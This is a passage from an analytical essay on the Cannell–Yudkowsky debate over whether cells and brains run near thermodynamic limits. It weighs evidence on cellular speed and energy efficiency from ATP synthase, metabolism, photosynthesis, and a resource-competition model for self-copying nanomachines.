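A biomedical engineering student objected that people don't build machines to do everything a cell does. The student suggested that a more useful question is whether a self-copying nanomachine could make biodiesel more efficiently than genetically engineered *E. coli*. The student was about 75% confident that nobody could copy DNA into RNA using much less energy than cells do, but didn't think a manufacturer would learn much from this.

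Cannell replied that human uses of biology were irrelevant because his claim concerned only biological goals. That makes the claim easier to defend but less relevant to what engineers can build, since a cell could be the best possible organism and still be a poor design for a factory. A wild bacterium has to find food, survive bad conditions and compete with its neighbours. A machine in a factory can have purified materials delivered to it and leave out the equipment for those tasks. Even *E. coli* in a stirred flask has more protein available for other uses if it can't make the parts for swimming.

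Another commenter pointed out that evolution can produce fast animals with good legs but not rocket cars, because too many of the intermediate steps would be useless. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to molecules in an explanation reproduced in *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. He says that evolution makes everything through errors in what it built earlier, and that "static cling" holds the resulting machinery together at its weakest joints.

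Proteins need weak joints to fold and change shape, so weak joints aren't always a flaw. A stronger machine also need not be faster or more efficient. But if evolution can reach only designs a few useful mutations away from existing ones, it can settle on the best nearby design without finding the best one overall.

### Limits from physics and limits from known parts

On 24 April 2023, a forum user called DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Cannell had estimated that a brain-like analog multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs about 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil calculated that thermodynamics allows a digital multiplication to use less than 0.32 electronvolts, because the only energy required is for erasing the 16 input bits. Cannell also counted the energy that brains and chips lose when they send signals along wires.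 DaemonicSigil answered that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

DaemonicSigil accepted that such savings might be impractical, but argued that the brain would then be hard to beat because of engineering limits, which a new invention can remove. In DaemonicSigil's view, calling these limits thermodynamic made them sound far more certain than they were. Cannell conceded that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation", but maintained that this was the relevant limit for the near future because almost nobody was working on reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits.

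The two also disagreed about reliability. Cannell argued that a reliable bit requires about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the Landauer limit, and that a machine can reach that limit only if it runs almost infinitely slowly and is wrong half the time. DaemonicSigil replied that a machine could recover most of the extra energy instead of losing it as heat.

This matters for cells because the biomedical student had noted that one ATP supplies almost 30 times the Landauer limit, and Cannell suspected the student of using the limit for unreliable bits. His figures roughly fit the formula

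minimum energy = kT ln(1/error rate)

For one error in 100,000, a plausible rate for copying DNA into RNA, this gives 11.5 kT, a little over half of one ATP. So if Cannell is right about reliability, a process that spends one ATP per letter is close to the limit. Copying DNA into DNA is more accurate, but even an error rate of one in ten billion requires only 23 kT by this formula, about a tenth of the 12 ATP that Kempes and colleagues count for each letter.

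Cannell also set reversible machines aside because, he wrote, nanotechnology is "fundamentally robotic" and so has to spend energy on changing matter irreversibly. Drexler's lowest figure for heat depends on the opposite assumption, that nearly every chemical step could be reversible. Nobody has built a system that would settle this. Either way, a limit for machines made from known parts is a weaker claim than a limit set by the laws of physics. It might be true that protein machines can't do much better, but that wouldn't rule out better machines of another kind.

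Cannell treats speed differently when he discusses the brain, which he considers slow but efficient. He expects AIs to surpass people mainly because "they will run faster using much more power". In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, he added that the largest effect of digital minds would probably be speed rather than energy efficiency. If an efficient brain can be a million times slower than an artificial mind, an efficient cell might also be much slower than an artificial cell. The brain's energy use also seems to vary more than a hard limit would suggest. Scientific American reports that a pigeon's neuron uses about a third as much energy as the average mammal's, though the smaller size of bird neurons may explain part of this.

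### How England's paper entered the debate

One commenter cited England's estimate of the heat *E. coli* must produce as support for Cannell's view that cells run near the thermodynamic limit. The commenter added that a nanomachine might need less energy than a bacterium by using fewer atoms and bonds or starting from more finished materials. Cannell quoted England's conclusion that the cell releases less than six times the minimum heat.

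The quoted passages concern heat and leave out England's remark that *E. coli* might grow much faster without releasing more heat. Readers who saw only the quotations could easily take the result as evidence that the bacterium already grows almost as fast as it can.

Cannell also described England's figure as six times a Landauer bound and used it to estimate that a cell contains between 10 and 100 billion bits. The estimate doesn't follow from England's result, because England calculated the minimum from the chance that all of a cell's peptide bonds break, without counting bits.

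Another of Cannell's sources did compare speeds. It estimated that a minimal silicon computer would need 510,000 seconds, nearly six days, to process the information involved in building a bacterium, more than 200 times as long as the bacterium takes. A commenter objected that the estimate specified the position of every atom, which a working cell doesn't require. Cannell thought this inflated the amount of information by perhaps a factor of ten or more. He also explained that the silicon machine was so inefficient because it used digital circuits and did one step at a time. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a bacterium would be faster than a well-designed machine.

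### Are cells on the frontier for speed and energy together?

Cannell's side could make a better argument than he did. Natural selection favors organisms that grow quickly and those that get more growth from their food. After billions of years, cells should have reached the Pareto frontier of speed and energy efficiency, where nobody could make their machinery faster without using more energy, or more efficient without slowing it down.

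Cannell expects anyone who thinks they have found a design flaw in an organism to be wrong, and he says this expectation has held up well so far. One of his examples is the vertebrate retina, which lies behind its own wiring. Biologists used to call this a mistake, but Cannell says the modern view is that it may be the better arrangement. He also cites the eye's ability to detect single photons, which is close to a limit on sensitivity but doesn't show how quickly an eye could respond.

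To establish the Pareto version for cells, its supporters would need four kinds of evidence:

1. **Joint measurements.** The speed and energy use have to come from the same machine under the same conditions, unlike F1's records for efficiency and speed.
2. **No better relatives.** If a mutant or another species has a version that is faster and equally efficient, the slower version isn't on the frontier.
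3. **A frontier that includes other materials.** A designer isn't restricted to proteins, so the best protein machine is the best possible machine only if nothing else can beat it.
4. **A steep frontier.** If doubling a cell's speed requires only twice the energy per copy, a designer with plenty of power may gladly pay.

The biological cases provide some evidence on the first two and very little on the others.

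| Case | In favour of the Pareto version | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The motor that makes ATP | F1 wastes almost no energy internally, even at high speed | F1 motors from different species differ about tenfold in speed |
| Metabolism | Cells accept less ATP from each sugar to make it faster | The two standard sugar pathways are off one calculated frontier; some mutants grow faster on glycerol |
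| A bacterium copying itself | Its heat may be within a small factor of a minimum | The estimated minimum permits far faster copying for the same heat |
| Photosynthesis | Nearly every absorbed photon is used in dim light | Crops store 1% or less of sunlight over a year; some engineered potatoes yield more |

F1 is the best case for the Pareto version. The tenfold difference in speed between species counts against it, because the slower motors can't compensate by being much more efficient than a faster one that already wastes almost no energy. But they may run at different temperatures, be more accurate, or last longer. A fair test would measure the speed and efficiency of several F1 motors under the same load.

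The metabolic evidence is mixed. It includes the clearest example of selection trading energy for speed, as expected of cells near a frontier. But the frontier calculated for sugar pathways is between ATP yield and driving force, so it concerns speed only indirectly. The glycerol mutants would be strong evidence against the Pareto version only if they also used no more energy per cell.

England's estimate, if roughly right, puts *E. coli* well short of the limit on speed at its present heat output. Physical constraints that the estimate leaves out may still prevent most of the implied speedup, so the estimate can't show whether cells are on the real frontier.

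Photosynthesis is much harder to reconcile with the Pareto version. When sunlight is the only input, output per square metre measures both speed and efficiency, and crops produce far less than solar panels by that measure. The engineered potatoes are a more direct test, because a solar panel can't grow or repair itself. Their higher yields count against the Pareto version, although nobody knows whether the plants would do as well in the wild.

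Selection also doesn't reward speed and efficiency equally everywhere, since wasteful cells and leaves can gain in ways that harm their neighbours. Selection could still move such organisms toward the frontier, but they might stop at a point no engineer would choose.

The Pareto version is therefore plausible for some protein machines, among the proteins that evolution could reach. Even there, it wouldn't show that a machine can't be much faster than a cell, because it allows faster machines that use more energy.

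### When a machine has to compete with cells

Cannell's emphasis on energy is most convincing for a replicator that lives in the wild and depends on scarce food. A commenter on another LessWrong post about nanomachines observed that life has already been selected for its ability to reproduce, so machines without some powerful new ability would lose the competition for resources.

A simple model shows when efficiency decides that competition. Suppose each gram of a replicator takes in energy at a rate aR, where R is the concentration of food and a measures how well the replicator collects it. Let m be the power each gram needs for upkeep, C the energy needed to build a new gram, and d the share of replicators that break down each second. The population stays level when energy intake just covers upkeep and replacement:

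aR = m + dC

The lowest food concentration at which it can survive is therefore

R = (m + dC)/a

The replicator with the lowest value wins, because it can keep growing until there is too little food for the others. If a machine needed 20 times as much energy as a bacterium both for upkeep and for building, it would have to collect food 20 times as well to survive at the same concentration. When food is very dilute, diffusion limits how fast it can reach anything of a given size, so a machine as small as a bacterium might be unable to do this. The formula doesn't include how fast the machine could assemble a copy.

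When energy is scarce, a replicator has to come close to matching cells on energy efficiency, or have some other advantage such as lasting longer. If cells were already near the minimum possible energy use, a replicator could be only slightly more efficient. Efficiency matters less when food is plentiful, because the fastest grower can use up most of it before scarcity begins. It also matters less if a machine can use a source of energy that cells can't, such as electricity from a cable. Cannell's phrase "nanorobots in general" covers all these machines, but his point about efficiency applies mainly to replicators that have to compete for scarce energy.

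### What the participants have said since

The argument's claims about brains drew further scrutiny. On 26 April 2023, a LessWrong post offered $250 for a review of Cannell's earlier work on brain efficiency, and in July another post announced the results of a prize contest. Forum users were still linking to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* in November 2025.

Another sceptic, who wrote a long LessWrong post on the chemical obstacles to nanomachines superior to life, later wrote that they had changed their mind about many things, but not about the points in that post. These include the difficulty of moving parts without water and of building without catalysts, so they concern whether such machines would work at all, as well as how much energy they would use.

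Yudkowsky still claims that biology leaves a lot of room for improvement. The online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares puts organisms far from the theoretical limits on energy efficiency. This is compatible with his 2021 remark about ATP synthase, which concerned a single motor and not a whole organism.

But the supplement to If Anyone Builds It also uses algae to argue that microscopic, self-copying, general-purpose factories are possible, and this argument doesn't require anyone to outperform a cell. It points out that algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. It compares their ribosomes to a universal 3D printer because they can build a huge variety of proteins from instructions.

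Cannell could accept all of this, since he thinks bioengineering is possible and disputes only that machines could be far better than cells. A designed factory that matched algae would be "weak nanotech" by his definition, but it could still grow about a thousandfold in ten days with enough light and nutrients.
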